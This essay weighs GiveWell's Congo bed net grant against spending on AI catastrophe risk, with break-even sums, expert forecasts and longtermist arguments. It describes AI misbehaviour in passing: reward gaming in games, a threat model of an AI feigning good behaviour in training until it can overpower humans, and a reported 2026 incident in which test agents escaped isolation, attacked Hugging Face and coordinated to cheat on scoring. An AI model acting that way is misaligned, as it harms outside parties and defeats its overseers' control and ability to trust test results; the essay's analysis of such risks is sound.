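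Lives saved account for roughly 10 of the 16, if every death averted is that of a child aged one to four. GiveWell gives averting such a death a weight of 127, and 127 units for $4,100 is about 10 times the benchmark. The rest comes from other benefits, mainly the higher incomes that children may earn as adults if they avoid malaria when young. Income made up between a quarter and two fifths of the benefits in GiveWell's 2023 model. The evidence for it is two studies of past campaigns to eradicate malaria, and GiveWell has so little confidence in them that it discounts their result by 70%. Even with no income effects, the Congo grant would be comfortably above the bar.

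The weight given to a child's life matters more. With the 2019 weight of 48, the lives saved would be worth only about 4 times the benchmark, and the grant would reach the bar only if the disputed income effects were counted. The trials measure how many children nets save, but they can't determine how to weigh a child's life against a poor family's income.

GiveWell also estimated the uncertainty around the 16, giving a 25th percentile of 5.4 times the benchmark and a 75th of 20.8. If these are ordinary quartiles, the true figure has about a one in four chance of being below 5.4, and a slightly higher chance of being below the bar. The best guess is much closer to the upper quartile than to the lower, so a large shortfall is more likely than an equally large excess. Even at 5.4, though, the grant would do over five times as much good as the benchmark. In GiveWell's earlier work on nets, ranges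 like this came from how unsure the researchers felt about each input, so the quartiles are partly judgement too. GiveWell warns readers not to take any of its cost-effectiveness estimates literally.

### Checking the prediction against the Congo survey

GiveWell has made bed net grants in the Congo since 2019, so it can check whether the earlier campaigns had the effects it predicted. In its 2023 report, it called its neglect of such checks a weakness. With the 2023–24 survey, it could check its predictions about child deaths.

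The study used the timing of net campaigns as a natural experiment. Provinces hold campaigns at different times, and parents don't plan births around them. Of two children in the same village, one may be born shortly after new nets arrive and the other a year before, when the old nets are worn out. If nets save lives, the first child should be more likely to survive. Comparing children within a province also avoids many of the problems with comparing countries, which differ in hospitals, incomes and record keeping.

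The first results looked very strong. On the April podcast, Brownstone reported that the risk of death from any cause was 27% lower with nets, with a confidence interval of 8% to 32%. He had initially given up on the mortality analysis, then returned to it with an AI coding assistant doing much of the data work. He said that in the exploratory stage he "just kept running regressions". Trying many comparisons makes it more likely that one will look impressive by chance, which is a reason to treat the early figure with some caution.

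By August the estimate was smaller. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* describes a comparison between children born in the year after a campaign and those born just before it, in rural areas with above-average conditions for malaria. Mortality was 1.3 percentage points (16%) lower among the children born after the campaign. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so the result is compatible with no effect or with one twice as large. If nets did nothing, chance would produce a difference this big about one time in nine. The evidence is stronger when the researchers test all the groups of children born after a campaign together, because chance would produce a pattern that strong only about one time in fifty.

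GiveWell's model had predicted that malaria deaths would fall by 28% in the first year. Malaria may cause up to half of all child deaths in these areas, so total child deaths should have fallen by at most 14%, which is close to the 16% observed. Malaria infections in the survey also fell by about as much as predicted. These results support the model but don't prove it, and they partly answer the worry that nets no longer work as well as they did in the 1990s.

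GiveWell also paid a Congolese research group, Marakuja, to interview people in five provinces, from health administrators to groups of village mothers. Some community and religious leaders complained that nets had gone missing, but overall the interviews matched the records of nets received and suggested that families valued their nets. GiveWell hired an independent researcher to repeat the mortality analysis and was still reviewing the results when it announced the grant.

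## The case for AI risk counting only people alive today

A donor who cares only about people alive today still has a reason to fund AI risk work, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion of them. Cutting the probability of that by one in a million would save 8,200 lives in expectation. To choose between AI and bed nets, she needs to know how likely the catastrophe is and how much her money would reduce that probability.

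### Nanda's one per cent

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), Neel Nanda argued that effective altruists should introduce newcomers to AI risk with roughly this argument. Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, thought that introductory courses spent too long on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. He isn't a longtermist. He values living people somewhat more than people in the near future and much more than people in the distant future, and he said this made basically no difference to his career choices.

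He claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime (and pandemics at least 0.1%). His own estimate for AI was higher, at 10–20%. He argues that anyone who believes the 1% claim has reason enough to consider working on the problem under most reasonable moral views. He points out that people already want bridges and planes to be far safer than one failure in a thousand, whether or not they have heard of expected value.

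If the chance of extinction is 1%, the expected death toll is 82 million, which makes the problem clearly important. Nanda accepts, though, that someone could agree with his argument and still reasonably think global poverty is a bigger problem.

### What a government should pay

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, an Oxford philosopher, ask whether the American government should spend up to $400 billion over ten years on reducing the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and they assume that the spending would lower the chance of such a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

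They then apply the method American agencies use for road safety. If people will pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the agency values a life saved at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses. If the catastrophe killed 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it, so the spending saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

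The argument works for a government, but it doesn't show that a donor should prefer this spending to bednets. Spending $400 billion to save 181,500 American lives in expectation comes to $2.2 million per life, over 500 times the cost of averting a death with nets in the Congo. If we count everyone in the world, the spending saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, and that lowers the cost to $16,000 per life, still about four times the cost with nets.

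Spending on AI might save more lives per dollar than the package as a whole. About $300 billion of the itemised spending goes on defences against pandemics, and at most $10 billion on AI. To save as many lives per dollar as bed nets, that $10 billion would have to avert 2.4 million deaths, by cutting the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by about 0.05 percentage points. That is half of the minimum effect claimed in the paper for the whole package, from a fortieth of the budget. An effect that large isn't absurd, because the paper relies on estimates by Toby Ord that make AI the largest of the three dangers. But the paper gives no figure for AI's share of the reduction.

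### The break-even sum

At about $4,100 per death averted, $1 billion spent on bed nets averts about 240,000 deaths, equal to 0.003% of the 8.2 billion people alive today. Spending $1 billion on AI risk would therefore save as many living people, in expectation, if it cut the probability of extinction by 0.003 percentage points.

How hard that is depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, the money must remove 3% of it. If the risk is 1%, the money must remove 0.3% of it, and if the risk is 10%, 0.03% of it.

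This calculation treats all deaths alike, but bed nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them. A footnote in Shulman and Thornley implies that the average American would lose about 44 years of life in a catastrophe. If that is roughly right for the world, and a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years, the reduction in risk needed to break even rises from 3 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000.

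GiveWell's moral weights allow a fuller comparison because they also count gains in income. The Congo grant produces about 48 units of value per $1,000, so $1 billion at that rate would produce about 48 million units. If everyone alive is given the weight of a forty-year-old, 86 units, extinction would destroy about 705 billion units. To match the grant's rate, $1 billion spent on AI risk would therefore have to reduce the probability of extinction by about 7 in 100,000.

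However, the Congo grant is unusually good, and GiveWell could hardly spend another billion as effectively. If we compare against programmes that only just reach its funding bar, at 6 times the benchmark instead of 16, the break-even cut in risk falls to about 2.6 in 100,000. The adjustments roughly cancel out, so 3 in 100,000 remains a fair summary.

Catastrophes that fall short of extinction matter a great deal to a donor who counts only people alive today. As 80,000 Hours notes, such a donor should regard the death of 100% of people as about 1% worse than the death of 99%. Nanda says he doesn't much mind whether a catastrophe causes extinction or the collapse of civilisation, since a collapse would be bad enough. A catastrophe that killed one person in ten would kill 820 million, so the break-even cut in risk for that event alone is 30 in 100,000. But such an event may be much more likely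 than extinction, and work that prevents one will often help to prevent the other.

The table gives the share of the risk that $1 billion of AI risk work must remove to match the Congo grant.

| Risk of the catastrophe | Everyone dies (deaths only) | Everyone dies (GiveWell's weights, with income) | One in ten dies (deaths only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 7% | 30% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 3% |
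| 10% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.3% |

The case also depends on when a catastrophe would happen. One in 2095 would kill few of today's adults, because most will be dead by then. Shulman and Thornley calculate that even in a 2035 catastrophe, about a fifth of the American life-years lost would belong to people not yet born in 2025. A donor who counts only people alive today therefore needs an estimate of the risk over the next two or three decades, but many published estimates run to 2100 or have no end date.

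### How AI could kill billions of people

Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score better, but it is hard to design a score that captures what people want. Shulman and Thornley describe a system that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the level, and when researchers moved the coin, it kept heading right. Such failures have done little harm because people could switch the system off or retrain it. The fear is that a far more capable system, able to plan and to understand its own situation, would recognise that it can't achieve its goal once someone switches it off. It would then have a reason to behave well in training until it and other systems could defeat any human response. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, mentioned engineered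 viruses and cyberattacks as possible means, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Competition increases the danger, since the company or state that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to release a system first.

The argument could fail at any step. Developers might learn to specify goals well, notice the deception, or never build a system capable of winning. Nanda himself wrote that the argument was by no means obviously right, but he found it plausible enough to support an estimate of 1%.

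### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. In 2023 it asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published those results in September 2026.

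Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because they publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. The answers on timing also raise doubts about how carefully people thought. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they didn't give even odds that every *occupation* would be automated until 2098. AI Impacts replies to critics in its *FAQ* that in 2023 it put the extinction question in four different ways and got similar answers each time. This makes it less likely that the wording produced the result, but the answers could still be wrong.

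Another problem for the present-generation argument is that an existential catastrophe might kill nobody. Humanity could be permanently disempowered, for example, with machines running the world while people live comfortably. The donor therefore can't use the whole 10% in the break-even calculation.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The 2050 figures are the most useful here because many people alive today will still have decades to live then. If the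 catastrophe killed only one in ten people, spending $1 billion would have to remove 3% of the risk in the slow case, or 0.6% in the rapid case, to match global health charities. It would have to remove less if more people died.

Some well-known researchers expect the danger much sooner. Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

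Medians don't show how far people disagree. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders have no consensus to defer to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. People on such lists define catastrophe differently, which explains some of the spread but surely not most of it.

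More discussion doesn't seem to narrow disagreement over AI risk much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought worried experts and sceptics together to find out why they disagreed about the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Their estimates began about 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved far towards the other. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

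Sceptics argue from history. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published by From the New World, points out that past industrial and scientific revolutions began with rapid innovation and then slowed, long before producing anything like superintelligence. Exponential progress eventually needs exponential resources. This is a good reason to expect AI progress to slow at some point, but a much weaker guide to how capable AI will be by then. A slowdown would be little comfort if it came after AI had overtaken the best human hackers and virologists.

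If LeCun is right, the present-generation argument fails. At a risk of 0.01%, spending $1 billion would have to remove 30% of the risk to match bed nets, and hardly anyone would claim that much. But a donor who only leans towards the sceptics would arrive at a much higher risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. Her overall estimate is about 2%, nearly all of it from the view she thinks is probably wrong. To bring it down to 0.1%, she would have to give the worried experts almost no weight, which is hard to justify when she can't say where their argument goes wrong.

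A low forecast can also be a poor reason to do nothing. One of Hanania's readers suggested that some forecasters expect no disaster because they expect governments to prevent it. If so, their forecasts already include the benefit of the work the donor is thinking of funding.

### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when they got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, as summarised in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý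 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know that the attack was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

This is evidence for parts of the argument. The Tetris program exploited its score inside a game, but these agents harmed an outside company to exploit theirs. Large numbers of them also worked together without anyone planning it. People who felt sure that developers could contain an experimental system while studying it should now be less sure.

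The later steps of the argument get much less support. The agents apparently hacked to get a better test result, and the investigators did not report a plan to gain lasting power over people. OpenAI had given them a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than it would be from agents assigned to do accounting. Breaking into one company is also much easier than overcoming every government that would try to stop them. Someone who estimated the risk of extinction at 1% in June might reasonably have raised that estimate to 2% by September, but raising it to 50% would be odd.

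Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had argued that smaller disasters would force governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the incidents by calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, which fits that argument. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this response was too little, since the companies could stop on their own. The panel finished its forecasts in June, before the incidents, and nobody yet knows whether its members would now raise or lower their estimates.

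### How neglected the problem still is

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which is few for a danger that so many researchers take seriously. If each costs $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the field costs about $300 million a year. That is only a little more than GiveWell's grant for nets in the Congo, and $1 billion would fund a second field of the same size for more than three years. 80,000 Hours estimates that many other AI risks each have tens of people working on them.

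AI risk is less neglected than it was in 2022, when Nanda wrote, which makes it less attractive to donors because the best projects are more likely to have been started already. AI companies have commercial reasons to stop their agents from attacking strangers, and they will do some of that work whether or not a donor pays for it. Governments have also started to intervene. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development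 of the most advanced systems.

This means donors to policy work are more likely to fund what someone else would have done anyway, but a well-prepared proposal also has a better chance of becoming law.

### Can a grant lower the risk?

No one has a reliable method for estimating how far a particular grant lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction by asking readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They claim that the spending would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand, and call this a low bar. They may be right, but the thought experiment only restates the probability in a form that is easier to picture. They admit that a full defence would take more space than they had.

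Another approach is to estimate the effect of expanding the whole field. Suppose the risk to people now alive is 3%, and $1 billion doubles the number of safety researchers for three years. If that removes a hundredth of the risk, the risk falls by 30 in 100,000, ten times the break-even figure. If it removes a thousandth, AI safety and nets are equally cost-effective. Both reductions seem modest, and donors can't tell from the field's record so far which is closer to the truth.

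Researchers can measure some intermediate steps, such as whether a new training method makes a model cheat less often, much as the old bed net trials counted malaria cases. GiveWell also has some trial evidence linking fewer malaria cases to fewer deaths. But nobody can check whether less cheating in tests lowers the chance of catastrophe without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens.

The forecasts for slow and rapid progress offer a rough starting point for estimating how much policy work could reduce the risk. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2050 is 4 percentage points higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. If $1 billion of policy work shifted one percentage point of probability from rapid progress to slow, it would cut the risk by 40 in 100,000, slightly more than the break-even figure for a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. But the one-point shift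 is a guess. The experts also didn't estimate what would happen if someone deliberately slowed AI down, which might differ from what would happen if progress were slow for other reasons. Slower progress would also mean that some people alive today die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

AI safety work might do harm. A technique that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to customers, and the extra income could fund more dangerous systems. Suppose $1 billion has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 10 in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 2 in 100,000, and buying nets is the better use of the money. If the odds are 70 to 30, the expected cut is 4 in 100,000, and AI safety work is slightly better.

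## The case for AI risk counting future generations

If a catastrophe ended humanity this century, the loss would include everyone who would otherwise have lived later, and there may be far more of them than there are of us. Longtermists think this makes reducing existential risk more valuable than almost anything else a donor can fund, including bed nets. Their argument goes like this:

1. A person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives.
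2. If humanity avoids extinction, an enormous number of people may live in future.
3. Preventing all those lives would be a great loss, on top of the deaths of people alive at the time.
4. Money spent on AI risk now can make extinction less likely.
5. We should compare options by expected value, even when the chance of making a difference is very small.
6. So money spent on AI risk does more good than the same money spent on nets.

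### Two versions of the sum

In the best-known estimate, Nick Bostrom estimated that 10⁵² people (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) could live for a hundred years each if humanity settles other solar systems and learns to run human minds on computers. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

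In the forum post *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader couldn't reproduce Bostrom's figure for the value of reducing existential risk. One per cent of 10⁵² future lives is 10⁵⁰, and multiplying by the cut in risk, 10⁻²⁰, gives 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's wording gives 10²⁰, which is ten billion times smaller. A discrepancy that large would ruin any estimate about malaria nets, but it doesn't change the conclusion here, which is one reason people distrust such calculations.

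Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use much smaller numbers in *The case for strong longtermism*. They define strong longtermism as a claim about the most important decisions we face, such as how a society should spend its money. The claim is that every option that is close to the best overall in those decisions is also close to the best for the far future, and does most of its good there. They count the far future as starting about a century from now.

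Their main estimate is that the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴. Small chances of space settlement account for most of that, so they also consider lower estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion people born each century. In *Summary*, a short version of their paper, Thornley derives 10¹⁴ from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years.

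For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe this century and estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. That would reduce the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. The table compares this with two other ways of reducing extinction risk, in lives saved per $100. Bed nets save about 0.025 lives per $100.

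| Expected future people | Finding the remaining large asteroids | Preparing for pandemics | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

If there will be 10¹⁸ future people, spending on any of the three dangers does more good than spending on bed nets, so the longtermist argument doesn't depend on AI. On the most cautious assumption, 10¹⁴ people, only spending on AI does more good than nets, so the argument relies on the least certain of the three estimates. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what money achieves in reducing AI risk. The asteroid risk is the best measured of the three, since astronomers can count asteroids and NASA has published what its survey cost.

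One billion dollars spent on bed nets averts about 240,000 deaths. If the same amount spent on AI risk work cut existential risk by 1 in 100,000, it would avert only a third as many deaths in expectation, counting only people alive today. It would match nets if 24 billion lives were at stake. About 8 billion of those people are already alive, and the other 16 billion would be born in less than two centuries at the present rate. So if $1 billion does cut the risk by that much, the case for AI risk work doesn't depend on there being 10⁵² future people.

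### Does it matter when people live?

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. If a buried drum of poison leaks and blinds a child, the harm is just as bad whether the child is born in 20 years or in 200. Effective altruists already count a child in Malawi as much as a child next door, so they would find it awkward to count a child less for being born later.

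Some economists apply *pure time preference*, counting wellbeing for less simply because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest rate defeats their argument. At 1% a year, a life that begins in 1,000 years counts for about one 21,000th of a life that begins today. If 100 million people are born every year forever, together they count for only about 10 billion. Adding the 8.2 billion people alive now gives about 18 billion, so cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth about 180,000 lives, somewhat fewer than nets would save.

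According to Greaves and MacAskill, nearly all moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided, and 38% of specialists in one survey agreed with a rate of zero. A reader who keeps the 1% rate can't accept strong longtermism, but still has more than twice as much reason to fund AI risk work as someone who counts only the living, and the choice between AI and bed nets becomes close.

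### Is extinction a loss to people who never exist?

On a *person-affecting* view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If everyone died tonight, the living would lose the rest of their lives, but the people who would have been born in 2300 would never exist, so none of them would be worse off. On this view, extinction is terrible because of the deaths, and the absence of later generations does not make it worse. Bostrom's sum requires something closer to the *total view*, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so adding a happy person is good in the same way as making an existing person happier.

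Most people's ordinary judgements seem to support the person-affecting view. Few of us think that a couple who decide not to have a child have harmed anyone, or that they need a good reason for not adding a happy life to the world.

The view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person has trouble with climate change. A serious climate policy changes which jobs people take, where they live and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. Most of the people alive in 2150 in a hot world would never have been born in a cooler one. The hot world is therefore not worse for them, provided their lives are worth living, and the view implies that their suffering gives us no reason to act. Greaves and MacAskill think this conclusion is clearly wrong.

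A *wide* person-affecting view avoids this by pairing people in one outcome with people in the other, who may be different people, and comparing how well off the two in each pair are. This view can count the hot world as worse without counting a smaller population as a loss. Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI remains important on this view because people might survive an AI catastrophe. An authoritarian leader could use AI police and an AI army to end all opposition, then hand power to an AI system that shares his values and never dies. Billions of people might live under it for as long as civilisation lasts. Preventing that would make future lives better without increasing the number of people who live.

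Their other scenario, in which machines kill or permanently suppress human beings and then settle the stars, is harder to classify. If the machines are conscious, the future contains a vast population whose lives could go well or badly. If they aren't conscious and have killed everyone, the outcome is just human extinction, and the only loss the person-affecting reader counts is the deaths of people already alive. If she rejects the premise that missing lives are a loss, she should therefore pay more attention to lasting tyranny and to what AI systems might experience. The case based on present people also still applies. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* rates it as still pretty good, though probably not the best use of money on such a view.

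The total view makes survival good only if future lives are, on average, worth living. On this view, someone who expects mostly suffering has reason to improve the future but not to prolong it.

Another objection is that even if extinction would be worse, this doesn't settle what we ought to do. Some philosophers compare individuals' claims one at a time and refuse to add up small benefits to many people. In the Congo, a bed net cuts a young child's risk of dying by a few tenths of a percentage point a year. If $1 billion of AI risk work cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the benefit to each living person is hundreds of times smaller, so on this view the children who would get nets come first.

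Greaves and MacAskill reply that we often have duties to provide tiny benefits to many people. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could hardly change any given person's prospects, but he may still have had a duty to fight. They accept that this differs from abandoning identified people who could be saved in order to help the many. Donating bed nets falls between these cases, because a donor knows which provinces she is helping but will never know which children would have died without them.

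### Matthews, Alexander and the made-up probabilities

One of Dylan Matthews's two objections to sums like Bostrom's, in a 2015 article, was that people make the probabilities up. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the first reduction would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, and the second would save less than a trillionth of one. Matthews had no faith that anyone could tell which figure was right.

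The blogger Scott Alexander replied that month in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He thought people could tell, because 10⁻⁶⁶ is far smaller than Matthews realised. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a hostile AI but is sucked up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. At the same moment, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie in a presidential election and the researcher wins the lottery for the second time running. Alexander put the probability of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who gives a $1,000 donation a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of making the difference is claiming that this is ten times less likely than all those events happening together.

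Alexander argues more broadly that a rough number is enough to settle a question when no believable alternative would change the answer. In an example he takes from 80,000 Hours, an average doctor in a rich country was estimated to add four years of healthy life per year of work, while donating a tenth of her salary to good charities could add 300. Even if the estimate for her work were fifty times too low, donating would still do more.

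Alexander is right about the numbers. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that $1,000 cuts the risk by about 10⁻¹¹, a million times more than Matthews's higher figure. With 10⁵⁰ lives at stake, even if their estimate were a trillion times too high, spending on AI risk would still do far more expected good than spending on bed nets.

This reasoning works equally well for absurd proposals, which was Matthews's other objection. A passage reproduced in *My expected value is bigger than yours* describes a wizard who says that humans are about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you aren't allowed to assign any claim a probability as low as 10⁻⁶⁶, he can name a number of lives large enough to make paying him the better bet. Bostrom calls this kind of case *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance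 of heaven is worth a lifetime of belief.

Part of the answer is that expected value depends on the difference paying makes. We have no reason to think paying the wizard makes extinction less likely than refusing, since another wizard could just as easily punish us for paying. The case for AI risk work is stronger, because researchers can describe how a system might come to resist control and can test ways of preventing it. But a reader who thinks paying is even slightly more likely to prevent extinction, and who puts no limit on the stakes, must still pay the $10.

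Alexander conceded that the argument from tiny probabilities is very shaky, and said that people concerned about AI mostly don't use it. But Matthews had heard several of them use it at the conference. Neel Nanda later argued from a 1% risk, without relying on tiny probabilities.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it always lets a tiny chance of enough value outweigh a certain good. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the certain option. But it will almost certainly save nobody, leaving the 1,000 to die. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the 1,000.

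Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a problem for preferring a certain good to a tiny chance of a far larger one. Suppose we can save 1,000 lives for certain. We might swap that for a 99.9% chance of saving a million, then for a slightly lower chance of saving a billion, and so on until the chance is tiny. Each swap looks like an improvement. If each one is, and "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the certainty we started with. To avoid that conclusion, we have to refuse a swap somewhere, which means turning down a larger prize, however large, because its probability is slightly lower. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that do this "timid" and show that they have strange implications of their own.

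Greaves and MacAskill tentatively side with expected value, but they list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case. They also reply that the probabilities may not be tiny. People wear helmets to reduce a one in a million risk of dying, which is roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles. If $1 billion cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, a large funder's chance of preventing one is ten times the cyclist's risk of dying.

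If $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts existential risk by one in 100,000, a private donor's $10,000 cuts it by one in ten billion. The same $10,000 spent on bed nets averts two or three deaths in expectation. A donor who ignores chances as small as one in ten billion might think Coefficient Giving is right to fund AI safety and still give her own money to nets. But 100,000 donors giving $10,000 each would give $1 billion, and it is hard to defend a rule under which each of them ignores what they could achieve together.

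She should also be consistent about the size of the future. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a credence of one in 10¹⁶ that 10⁵⁶ people will live is enough for an expected 10⁴⁰ people. The arithmetic is valid, but anyone who won't let tiny probabilities decide the question must reject that figure, along with most of Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴. She can keep the figure of 10¹⁴, because most people don't think it a remote possibility that humanity will last a million years on Earth. On that figure, $1 billion spent on AI risk still does thousands of times as much good as the same sum spent on bed nets, if it cuts the risk by anywhere near 1 in 100,000.

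### Thorstad's result

All these calculations assume that humanity will have a long future if it survives the present danger. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, showed how much the results depend on that assumption. He accepts expected value and the total view for the sake of argument, and begins with a model he credits to Toby Ord.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, for ever. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

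*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If existential risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1% a century.

Suppose a donor removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival secures the current century, worth *v*, and the expected future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

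Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk started at 20% or at 2%. A higher starting risk gives the donor more to remove, but it also shortens the future she is protecting, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only *v*, the value of one century. If we instead compare equal cuts in percentage points, a higher starting risk makes the cut less valuable. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a tenth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%.

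More optimistic assumptions don't make reducing a high risk enormously valuable. If the risk is 20% per century and value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth is worth half the present century's value. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value. Growth produces enormous values only when the risk is low. With squared growth and a risk of 0.2% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times the present century's value.

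Thorstad's model defeats the claim that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, but it doesn't show that nets are better. If ten billion people are born each century, *v* is worth about ten billion lives, and spending $1 billion on AI risk does as much good as spending it on nets if it removes about one part in 40,000 of this century's total risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI. If AI makes up a tenth of the total risk, that is about 40 times the reduction needed to match nets.

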